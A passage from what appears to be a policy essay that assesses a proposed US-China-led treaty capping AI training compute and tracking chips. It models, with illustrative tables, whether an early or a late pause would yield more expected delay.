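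The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-class chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. The United States and China would initially run the agreement through a joint council, and would use trade benefits, sanctions and other pressure to get other countries to join.

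This goes further than freezing AI where it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of even that size, though people could keep using existing models. But a fixed limit allows more capable models as methods improve. At the slowest rate that Peter Barnett cites, the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. To prevent this, the treaty would also ban some AI research.

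The treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and that it would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. Because they propose starting in stages, chip tracking could begin soon, but governments would still have to agree to the ban itself.

They give several reasons not to simply wait for that point. AI could start improving itself quickly, chips could spread to more places, and more companies could learn to make the parts that only a few suppliers make today. Any of these could make the treaty impossible to verify. If they are right, support for the treaty could arrive after it can no longer be enforced.

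A treaty meant to last decades would also have to be very stable. At a breakdown risk of 2% a month, a pause planned for 20 years would last only about 50 months on average. To have an even chance of lasting the full 20 years, it would need a breakdown risk of about 0.3% a month. The partial nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol have both lasted more than 20 years, but their members gave up much less than a country that renounced superintelligence would.

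### An early attempt compared with a late one

The formula for expected delay can show the relative importance of the two difficulties. Suppose a pause is planned for 24 months, and an early attempt has a 5% chance of adoption and a 2% monthly risk of breakdown, while a late attempt has a 40% chance of adoption and a 15% monthly risk. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

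| Attempt | Chance of adoption | Monthly risk of breakdown | Average time held (months) | Expected delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 2% | 19.1 | 0.95 |
| Late | 40% | 15% | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Late, after preparation | 40% | 8% | 10.7 | 4.3 |

The early pause would last about three times as long, but governments are eight times as likely to adopt the late one, so the late attempt has the larger expected delay. The two expected delays would be equal if the early pause's chance of adoption rose to about 13.6%. That is still low, so someone only slightly more optimistic about early support could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

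Neither figure is large. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks (about 1.4 months) is longer than the expected delay from the early attempt. However, it covers only one company and one stage of training.

Changing one input at a time shows what each attempt most needs:

| Change | Early attempt (months) | Late attempt (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Double the chance of adoption | 1.9 | 5.2 |
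| Halve the monthly risk of breakdown | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Double the planned length to 48 months | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Making the early pause less likely to break down would add almost nothing to its expected delay. Even if it could never break down, the expected delay would be only 1.2 months, because there is only a 5% chance that governments would adopt it. Its supporters should therefore concentrate on getting it adopted. Planning a longer late pause would also add almost no expected delay, because the agreement would probably collapse long before its planned end. Negotiators would do better to accept a shorter term in exchange for stronger inspections.

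Preparation adds about 1.7 months to the late attempt, more than the early attempt yields in total. The reduction from 15% to 8% is as speculative as the other inputs, but measures such as chip registries, tested monitoring equipment and inspectors could produce it. Governments can start on all of them without pausing AI development.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a late pause starts too late. The late pause's expected delay has to be multiplied by the chance that it starts in time. With the inputs above, the late attempt is better only if that chance is above about 37%, or about 22% after preparation. Someone who thinks AI could go from alarming to uncontrollable within a few months should favour the early attempt, even at 5%.

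The comparison also ignores that people can try both. If the early attempt had no effect on the later one, trying both would be worth about 3.5 months. Each percentage point in the chance of late adoption is worth about 0.065 months, so the early attempt would do more harm than good only if it lowered that chance by more than about 15 points, from 40% to 25%. After preparation, when a late pause is worth more, a drop of about 9 points would be enough to cancel the early attempt's benefit.

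Most of any such effect would come from failed attempts. Grace expects an enacted pause to make the next one easier, but in this example governments enact the early pause only 5% of the time. Suppose that success raises the later chance of adoption by 30 points, while failure lowers it by 2. The average effect is then a loss of 0.4 points, because failure is much more common. If failure instead raises the later chance by 2 points, the average effect is a gain of 3.4. A failed bill could help by leaving behind a tested text and a group of legislators who understand it, or hurt by making AI safety a cause that only one party supports. Sponsors of a bill that will probably fail, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, can influence which happens by seeking co-sponsors from the other party before reintroducing it.
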